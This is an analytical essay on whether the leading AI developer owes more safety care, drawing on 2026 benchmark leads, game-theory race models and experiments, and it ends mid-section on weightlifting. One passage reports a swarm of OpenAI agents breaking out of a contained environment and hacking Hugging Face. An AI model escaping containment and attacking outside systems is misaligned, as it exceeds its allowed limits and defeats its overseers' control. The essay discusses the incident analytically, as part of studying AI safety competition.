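# Whether the leading AI developer has a special duty of safety, and how it can keep rivals from cutting corners

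## What it means to lead in AI, and what followers do to catch up

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers or frontier labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind) were in the lead. xAI and Meta competed in the same market, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were some way behind. All these companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, and to be first to the next level of capability.

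The leader is the developer whose AI system performs best on a stated measure at a given time. A follower is a developer trying to catch up with or overtake the leader. The lead is the gap between the leader and its nearest follower, which people usually state in months of progress. A leader that is a few months ahead can, at least in principle, use some of that time to be more careful and still be first. This raises the questions of whether the leader has duties that followers do not, and whether it can use its position to keep followers careful.

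### Safety work and its cost

Safety work begins before pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. At that point a developer can secure the computers that will hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. During training, developers work on alignment, which means getting the system to act as people intend.

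Staff and outside specialists then test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether it evades instructions. Some developers compare the results with risk levels they set beforehand. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had outside bodies, including the British government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR, test Claude Fable 5.2 before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

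After a release, the developer's work shifts to blocking misuse, monitoring, and deciding who gets access to what. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms. Paying subscribers get Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations can apply for Mythos through programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

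A developer's safety cost is the time, money or performance it gives up to make a system safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs", in a post that appears in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.) Anthropic gave a more concrete example in November, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress fell short, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises Amodei's account that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities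 to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were to follow. Smaller research runs continued during the delay, so the company expected to recover part of the lost time.

Cutting corners means skipping or shortening safety work to move faster. A developer might give outside testers four days when they need four weeks, start a training run before the weights are secure, or decide on thin evidence that a model falls below a risk threshold. None of this shows up in benchmark scores, and an outsider can hardly tell a shortened test from an efficient one. Failures are easier to see. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, wrote that OpenAI "effectively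 lost control of its technology". The incident shows why containment matters, but it does not by itself prove that OpenAI had cut corners, since a careful developer can also have a failure that nobody foresaw.

### How to measure a lead

Most measures of AI capability rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. An index combines results from many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI computes its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from more than 50. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the ECI. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that uses a different scale.

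Analysts convert ECI points into time because points mean little on their own. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of seven points is worth about six months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed ones since January 2026. It finds an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. It also likens the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A lead in months is thus uncertain by several months, about as long as the leads themselves.

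AI developers can also be ranked by revenue or market value. Revenue reflects what customers will buy, which depends partly on price, reliability and sales effort, and market value reflects what investors expect, so neither necessarily tracks capability. In mid-September 2026 Martin called Anthropic the world's most valuable AI startup, but that autumn OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. The order on the ECI also depended on the subject. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

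Public indexes also leave out most systems that companies have not released. Epoch's data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics, but no ECI score for it. This matters for safety because a developer can run a more capable model internally for some time before any outsider can rank it.

### How short leads are

GPT-4 was first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch counted 17 successive leading models between then and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed the longest of these, at 98 days.

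These figures overstate turnover among companies because they count models, and a company often overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini held first place for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, so the company led for 194 consecutive days. For the question of what a developer owes, the relevant figure is how long the company leads, which can be several times the median for a model.

Epoch also counts any rise in the top estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores as new data arrive. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. A later version of Epoch's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, with 161.3 to Fable 5's 161.0, although neither company had released anything in between. The confidence intervals for both models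 run from roughly 158 to 170, so it would have been more accurate to call them tied.

In the November essay that announced the delay, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei runs one of these companies and used the estimate to show that six weeks is a real sacrifice, so it is worth checking against outside data. Epoch's figures from June 2026 roughly match his estimate. At a rate of 14 points a year, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was about five months behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max about seven. The estimate fits xAI less well, since its Grok 4.3 Beta was more than ten months behind by the same calculation and scored below several Chinese models.

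Six weeks of progress at the ECI's usual rate comes to about 1.6 points, slightly less than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 that autumn. A delay of that length can decide who is first. Each month of delay may also matter more than it used to. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI.

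### Who was ahead in late 2026

Three companies were close together at the top. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in late October 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed it by mid-November with 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was in second place on 17 November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later, Google was back in third place with Gemini 4 Neon (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark called GDPx, with 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but rated it poor at software engineering.

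| Measure, November 2026 | First | Behind it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (general) | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra; Google: Gemini 4 Neon, 61 | PYMNTS; Artificial Analysis |
| Coding Agent Index | Google: Gemini 4 Neon, 59 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both 58 | Artificial Analysis |
| AA-Robotics | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, 79 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, 75 | Artificial Analysis |
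| GDPx (high-value professional work) | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | Not compared here | Kan and colleagues |

Google ranks first in coding by about one point, and each model ran inside its own company's coding tool, so the scores reflect both the model and the tool. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* nonetheless claims the top rank. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models held the top two places on the ECI, but that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own work.

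How far Chinese developers appear to trail also depends on the scoring. The day before Gemini 4 Carbon appeared, Artificial Analysis began giving more weight to secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. The Chinese open models had not changed, but their scores fell by tens of percent overnight, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. The new tasks may well be the better test.

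### Catching up, and the pressure to cut corners

Followers can catch up in many ways without cutting corners on safety. They can release more often, as Google did with four models in seven weeks. They can charge less, as Meta did when it priced Muse Ember, a model for repetitive tasks, at $0.10 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of text), against $8 for Fable 5.2. They can also specialise, or publish their models' weights so that others build on their work, as Baidu did in November. Some of these methods leave less time for testing, but a large company can test several models in parallel, so Google's pace alone is not evidence that it skipped anything.

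Catch-up pressure is the incentive to cut corners that comes from being behind or from fear of falling behind, so the term covers the leader too. Martin describes the position of Anthropic and OpenAI as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Each company has reason to go fast, because that wins the market if its rival goes slow and avoids losing it if its rival goes fast, even if both would prefer that both went slow. Martin thinks investors add to this pressure. In September the two companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week that their chiefs called for slower development.

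The comparison is useful, but the textbook version assumes that the players choose once and cannot see each other's choice. AI companies choose repeatedly, watch one another closely and hire from the same pool of researchers, and a company that causes a disaster may lose more than its place in the ranking. We cannot tell from the comparison how strong the pressure is, or whether it is stronger for a follower close behind the leader or for one far behind.

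### Two separate questions

Being ahead raises the moral question of whether the leader owes more care than a follower does, and the causal question of whether the leader can change how much care followers take. Amodei's defence of Anthropic depends on the answers to both. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a "race to the top", his company's name for competition in which one developer's safety practices push others to match them, works better for the leading company. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the critic thezvi, builds on this concession, arguing that a company that races to set an example leads others to race as well as to copy its precautions.

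Even if the leader does influence its rivals, that does not show that it owes more than they do. Amodei notes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. If the second or third developer can also influence its rivals, then influence is a poor reason to think the leader has a special duty. The leader's influence may also do more harm than good, in which case its duty might be to stop trying to lead.

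If followers ignored the leader completely, it would have no duty to steer them, since nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do. But the leader would still be the first to run a system with new abilities, and the first to expose other people to its flaws. That could be reason enough to test more carefully than anyone else, even without rivals. A leader may also do everything it morally should and find that followers use the extra weeks this takes to overtake it.

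Leads in AI have been short and divided, which makes it harder to assign a special duty of safety to the leader. A duty that fell on whoever was first would have passed between companies several times in the autumn of 2026. In November, Anthropic led on the Intelligence Index and OpenAI led on GDPx, so the duty would have fallen on a different company depending on the measure. Either the developers at the front share the duty, or it depends on something steadier than rank, such as how dangerous a developer's best system is.

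## What formal models say about leads and caution

Whether a leader can pull its rivals towards caution depends on incentives, and researchers have used game theory for more than a decade to study the incentives in an AI race. Game theory treats each developer as a player that does what is best for itself, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. The numbers in these models are invented or borrowed, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely a disaster is. The models are useful because their assumptions are explicit, so we can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

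### A lead as a budget for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team with e = 0 does not care which team succeeds and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

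In a model with two teams that know each other's capability, the leader's advantage, Δ, is measured in the same units as safety. A lead of 0.2 means that the follower could catch up by giving up a fifth of full safety. If full precautions added five months to development, a lead of 0.2 would equal one month.

Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
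- It can undercut the leader by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it the higher score. It then wins, and expects almost s − Δ.

The follower undercuts if s − Δ > s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety, Δ is the lead and e is enmity. This simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to win, and to win as safely as possible. It therefore raises its safety to Δ/e and stops there, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1:

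leader's safety = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but do not write out the follower's comparison. Lower levels of safety can also be equilibria if the follower sets its own safety lower still, but the follower never gains by doing so.

With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
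| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4, which would be worth just under 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the follower, so it would undercut. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, both options would be worth 0.2 and the follower would have no reason to undercut.

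Enmity matters so much because it affects how much safety the follower is willing to give up, as the follower's column shows. When enmity is 1, the follower is willing to drop every precaution, and the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead. When enmity is 0.5, the follower is unwilling to let its safety level fall below 0.2, and the leader can maintain a safety level of twice its lead.

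Halving enmity therefore increases caution as much as doubling the lead does. To reach a safety of 0.8 while enmity stays at 1, the leader would have to widen its lead from 0.2 to 0.8, which would be hard when companies are only a few months apart. The model also predicts that the winner of a tied race will have zero safety, however small the enmity, because the lead is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also average over all possible leads by drawing each team's capability at random. If capability varies over the same range as safety, their formula gives two teams a 67% chance of disaster at enmity 1, 42% at enmity 0.5 and 23% at enmity 0.25. Five teams at enmity 1 have an 83% chance. (The results differ when teams know less about one another.)

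In this model the leader always wins and the follower never builds anything, so whether there is a disaster depends only on the leader's safety. The follower matters only because its threat can influence the leader. The leader would then bear the whole responsibility for the outcome. But this conclusion assumes that there is a single winner, that only the winner's system is dangerous, and that the race has a definite end.

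### When the follower can gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between states in which either side can cause the disaster. Both sides gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck, and move up from level 1 to level 3, so a follower can catch up. In each period a side can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version its knowledge allows has the best chance of winning and the highest risk of disaster, while a version one step below is weaker but safer. A side that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk, which rewards waiting. A disaster reduces each side's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces it by e, which is less than 1.

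The follower's choice depends on how much it minds losing and how good its weaker technology is. If it does not mind much, or if its version would probably fail, it waits, and a clear lead is safer than a tie, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But a follower that badly wants to win, and has a decent chance with its current technology, will gamble at the limit of its knowledge. A tie is then safer than a lead, because a follower that had caught up could get the same performance from a version it understood better.

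The outcome depends on the product of enmity and what the authors call low-tech performance, which is roughly the chance that the follower's weaker version ends the race when it is used. Under the paper's conditions, nobody takes any risk while this product is at most twice the risk of a cautious deployment. In one example, a cautious deployment has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, so the limit is 0.02. Above that limit, a tie is more dangerous than a gap until the product passes a second, higher threshold, after which the gap is more dangerous.

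The leader may also take more risk if it expects the follower to gamble, because deploying early might win the race before the follower can cause a disaster. When Stafford and colleagues changed the model so that an accident harmed only the side responsible, this motive disappeared but their main results held. A leader is more willing to wait if it expects that a follower who caught up would also be careful, because it would then lose less if the follower did catch up.

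Easing the tradeoff between safety and performance can make the race more dangerous by persuading both sides to use a technology they had been avoiding. In an example with enmity at 0.3, if the most powerful version carried a risk above about 20%, both sides held back while one was ahead and used a weaker version if they drew level. If the risk was below about 17%, both used their most powerful version at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall danger, though further cuts would reduce it.

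Enmity was the only one of these factors for which an increase never lowered the risk. The results assume the safest equilibrium when there are several, meaning that the two sides coordinate on the best outcome open to them, so a real race could go worse.

### Speed, risk and the length of the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to calculate which behaviour becomes common among developers. Developers in the model copy whatever has worked for others, with some errors, rather than working out the best reply to each other.

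Building the technology takes a number of rounds. In each round a developer plays SAFE, which has a cost, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and is s times as fast. The faster developer collects a small benefit every round. The first to finish takes a large final prize, or shares it if there is a tie. A developer that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, and other developers may also catch it cheating. Some developers always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then copy their rival's last move.

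When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else. If everybody is unsafe, the prize arrives s times as fast, but each developer keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group are therefore better off safe if s(1 − p) < 1, that is, if p > 1 − 1/s. A single developer has a stronger incentive to be unsafe, because it takes the whole prize instead of half when its rival is safe. On average across safe and unsafe rivals, an unsafe developer earns 3s(1 − p) times as much as a safe one, so safe behaviour spreads on its own only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

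Suppose that cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. The model then has three regions:

- With a risk above 78%, developers become safe without being forced.
- With a risk between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off safe, but they drift towards unsafe development. This is where safety needs enforcement.
- With a risk below 33%, unsafe development is both what spreads and what pays best for the group.

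If cutting corners doubled a developer's speed, the middle region would run from 50% to 83%.

Han and colleagues conclude that enforcement in the low-risk region could do harm by delaying the benefits. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. They report that the regions stay the same when a setback also hits the other racers, but they don't count harm to anyone outside the race. A 30% risk of disaster might be a good bet for the companies and a terrible one for everybody else, so the model gives no reason to forgo enforcement against such a risk.

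In a very long race, the final prize is remote and the small benefits along the way matter more, so safe behaviour usually takes over unless disaster and detection are both unlikely. Adding developers that answer SAFE with SAFE and UNSAFE with UNSAFE changes almost nothing in a short race, but in a long one these developers do better than unconditionally safe ones when cheats are unlikely to be caught. This is a problem for a leader that hopes to set an example, because reciprocity works worst when the prize seems close, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners. However, all the developers in this model start in the same position, so we can't use it to learn whether a leader's example has more influence than anyone else's.

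### A race without a finish line

So far no AI company has won for good, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that never ends. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to advance its capability, at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g below 1. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it is possible only while the more capable system is beyond what safety knowledge can handle. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

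Firms that race gain speed of 1 − g over firms that keep pace with safety. If both race, this adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of each firm's profit. If one races while the other does not, its own extra capability adds (1 − g)α. The authors compare these two figures with the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
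- Between the two figures, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A leader then gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two figures are 0.5 and 1.

In the pacing equilibrium, only the leader slows down at first. It advances a certain distance beyond the safety threshold and then waits while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. After that, both firms advance only as fast as safety does. The follower's rapid progress adds no danger because a more capable system already exists. The leader benefits from giving up its lead because it expects the follower to slow down once they are level.

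If the leader cannot expect the follower to slow down too, slowing down is a mistake. In one case, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is only slightly ahead. Against a rival that never slows, racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader, in units of its current profit, while slowing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396. The difference is only 1.5%, but a profit-maximising leader would race. Both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but the leader cannot bring this about by slowing down on its own.

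In the model, a leader can also wait too long to slow down. Once its system is far enough beyond what safety knowledge can handle, a pause would mean so much lost growth and continued danger that the leader never stops racing.

Fiercer rivalry (a higher β) can make cooperation easier in this model, whereas it is always harmful in the models with a finish line. If the hazard beyond the safety threshold is constant, a higher β lowers the level of danger at which pacing becomes possible, because each firm's progress cancels more of the other's and they gain less from racing together. Cooperation suffers instead from the prospect of gaining on a rival that has slowed down.

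### More than one prize, and more than two rivals

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which the winner does not take everything. A month's head start raises a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by only about 8%, and a lab that misses the prize still has a valuable business. Three identical labs nevertheless race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

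Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at that speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts. The model is more informative about how much safety each lab demands in return for a delay. Three labs acting as one would accept another month if it lowered the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would demand a reduction of 8.25 points, or 33 times as much. Impatience and the lab's counting only a third of the hazard account for 0.75 of those points, and the contest for the prize accounts for the other 7.5. The contest matters less if the initial danger is smaller.

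In this model, if every lab published its findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a tie leads to no safety at all, because tied teams can still get ahead and win by dropping precautions.

More competitors make matters worse in most of these models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by her university (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would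 hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to caution should cause its rivals to slow down as well. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. When labs are roughly level, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that a lab keeps anyway, where N is the number of labs. This always holds with two labs, but the prize must be worth more than 3 times that business with three labs and more than 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Rivals slow down when the prize is large because one lab's slowdown improves the others' chances, and a lab that is already likely to win a large prize gains proportionally little from more speed.

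It is therefore uncertain, even in theory, whether a leader's restraint will spread to its rivals. Restraint is more likely to spread when the leader has one serious rival than when it has four, and in late 2026 the leading developer had at least two.

Followers may also have their own reasons to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy too early, particularly when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments, leaving the leader to take the risks of going first.

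### When any developer's system can cause the disaster

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. Suppose instead that both teams finish their systems and that either system can cause the disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety was 0.4 and the follower's 0.2. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so a second dangerous system can undo much of the leader's care. The teams would choose different safety levels under these rules, however, since a follower that expected to lose would now gain from making its own system safe.

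It also changes what the leader should work on. A leader with safety of 0.9 and a follower with 0.5 together have a 45% chance of avoiding disaster. Making the leader's own system perfect raises that chance to 50%, while getting the follower from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it to 54%. With three followers at 0.5, even a perfect leader leaves only a 12.5% chance. As the number of systems that can cause a disaster grows, the leader's own caution achieves less and its influence on others matters more. Gan reaches a similar result with labs that each add a third of the hazard. When one lab adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the total risk falls much less than it would if a rule applied to all of them.

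A shared risk can also fail to deter anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI as a choice between deploying now and waiting, and in this model the size of the loss from a catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. For example, if a rival is going to deploy a system with a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which every developer would lose 1,000, a developer expects to lose 100 whether it deploys the same system or waits. Only the prize then affects its choice, and this would still be true if the catastrophe were ten times worse.

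That reasoning holds only if the risk is the same whoever deploys, which is often not true for a leader. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, the danger depends on the most capable system in existence, so only the leader can reduce it by stopping. The reduction lasts only until the next developer reaches the point where the leader stopped.

The leader and the follower can also disagree about when the danger is great enough to justify pausing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race for superintelligence or pause. Each country has one threshold for how costly losing control must be before it would pause if its rival paused too, and another for pausing even if its rival kept racing. The thresholds depend on the gap in capability and differ between the leader and the follower.

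A leader that believes its rivals are careless might instead try to win before they can deploy. Stafford and colleagues found this motive, and any developer that distrusts the others can use it to justify going faster. It only makes sense if winning stops everyone else. In their model, a successful deployment ends the race, and nobody can cause a disaster afterwards. No AI release has had that effect so far, so a leader that rushes to deploy before a careless rival takes the extra risk and still faces the rival's release.

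## How people behave when they fall behind or follow a leader

In the formal models, developers either work out their best strategy or gradually learn it. Real people may do neither, so economists pay volunteers to play games with similar incentives, or study real contests. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on AI companies, so the evidence comes from online volunteers, students, weightlifters and fund managers. We can still learn from it whether people take more risks when they are behind, and whether they follow when somebody else makes a sacrifice first.

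### An experimental AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

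Unsafe development also paid better in every round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When one player chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player earned 0.6. These sums were small compared with the prize of 100 units (£2), which went to whoever was ahead at the end, or was split if the players tied.

In return, Unsafe players risked losing everything they had earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half of it. Only players who won or tied could lose their earnings this way, and their rivals lost nothing when it happened. In many of the formal models, by contrast, all players share the catastrophe.

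The table compares two players' expected earnings in a race of average length (nine rounds) with the choices players actually made from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Each earns if both are always Safe | Each earns if both are always Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

At the two higher levels of risk, players would have earned far more if both had stayed Safe, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time. One reason is that a single Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe wins the whole prize instead of half. In a nine-round race, that choice carries a risk of only 10%, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

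Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting data, but the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict that player's choices in the race.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe more often. But 69% of them were South African, against 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other traits, the level of risk had no significant effect.

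### Copying a rival and falling behind

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Such exploratory findings need a new experiment to confirm them, because a researcher who makes enough comparisons will find some pattern by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after a rival did. Chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about twice in a thousand tries.

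The evidence on position is weaker. Players chose Unsafe less often when they were further ahead, with a coefficient of -0.296 per step (p = 0.048). A one-step lead would lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. This result is statistically significant only when the analysis controls for the player's first-round choice. Without that control, the coefficient is -0.238 (p = 0.113).

The control makes sense because players in this game get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in front. That can hide any drop in risk-taking that a lead causes. But the figure of -0.296 also applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, a lead went with slightly more risk-taking in the same model. In a simpler version with one effect of position for all situations, that effect was not significant.

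The results are also weaker in the preregistered type of regression, where the rival's previous choice (p = 0.057) and the player's position (p = 0.064) both narrowly miss the 5% significance threshold. Despite the paper's title, the experiment is better evidence that players copy each other's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them take risks.

A leader that hopes to set an example needs to know whether people copy a rival who is ahead more than one who is behind. Players responded to what their rival did, but Fernández Domingos and Han's regressions show no significant difference between responses to a rival ahead and a rival behind.

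Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, but the rules make this almost inevitable, so it isn't evidence that leaders were more careless. Everyone moves at least 1 step per round, and each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so unless there is a tie, the winner is the player who chose Unsafe more often. An AI company can also get ahead through better research, more computing power or more money. The experiment doesn't include leaders who got ahead in these ways and could give up some of their lead to be more cautious.

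### Four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model like that of Han and colleagues. It has the same three strategies, here called Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe (which starts with Safe and then copies the rival). It adds a fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. The addition matters because many volunteers opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival. Two Conditionally Safe players stay Safe for the whole race, while two Conditionally Antisocial Safe players stay Unsafe. If a player of one type races a player of the other, they take turns being Unsafe.

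When players reliably copy success, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, the hostile opener at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe does badly at every risk level because a rival can open with one Unsafe choice, stay half a step ahead and take the prize. Conditionally Safe does well at 90% partly because, against an Unsafe opponent, it stays half a step behind, loses, and so avoids the risk that comes with winning.

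This version of the model predicts almost no Unsafe choices at 90%, whereas the volunteers chose Unsafe 56% of the time. To fit the data, the researchers had to assume a great deal of noise. At the best-fitting setting, a player who meets someone earning 50 units more switches to that person's strategy 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model can explain how an early Unsafe choice leads to more of them, but none of its four strategies depends on who is ahead, so it is not evidence that falling behind has an effect.

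### Risk-taking in other contests

Better evidence on position comes from professional weightlifting. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete has six attempts and announces the weight before each one. A heavier lift scores more but is more likely to fail, so the announced weight shows how much risk the athlete is taking, separately from whether the lift succeeds.

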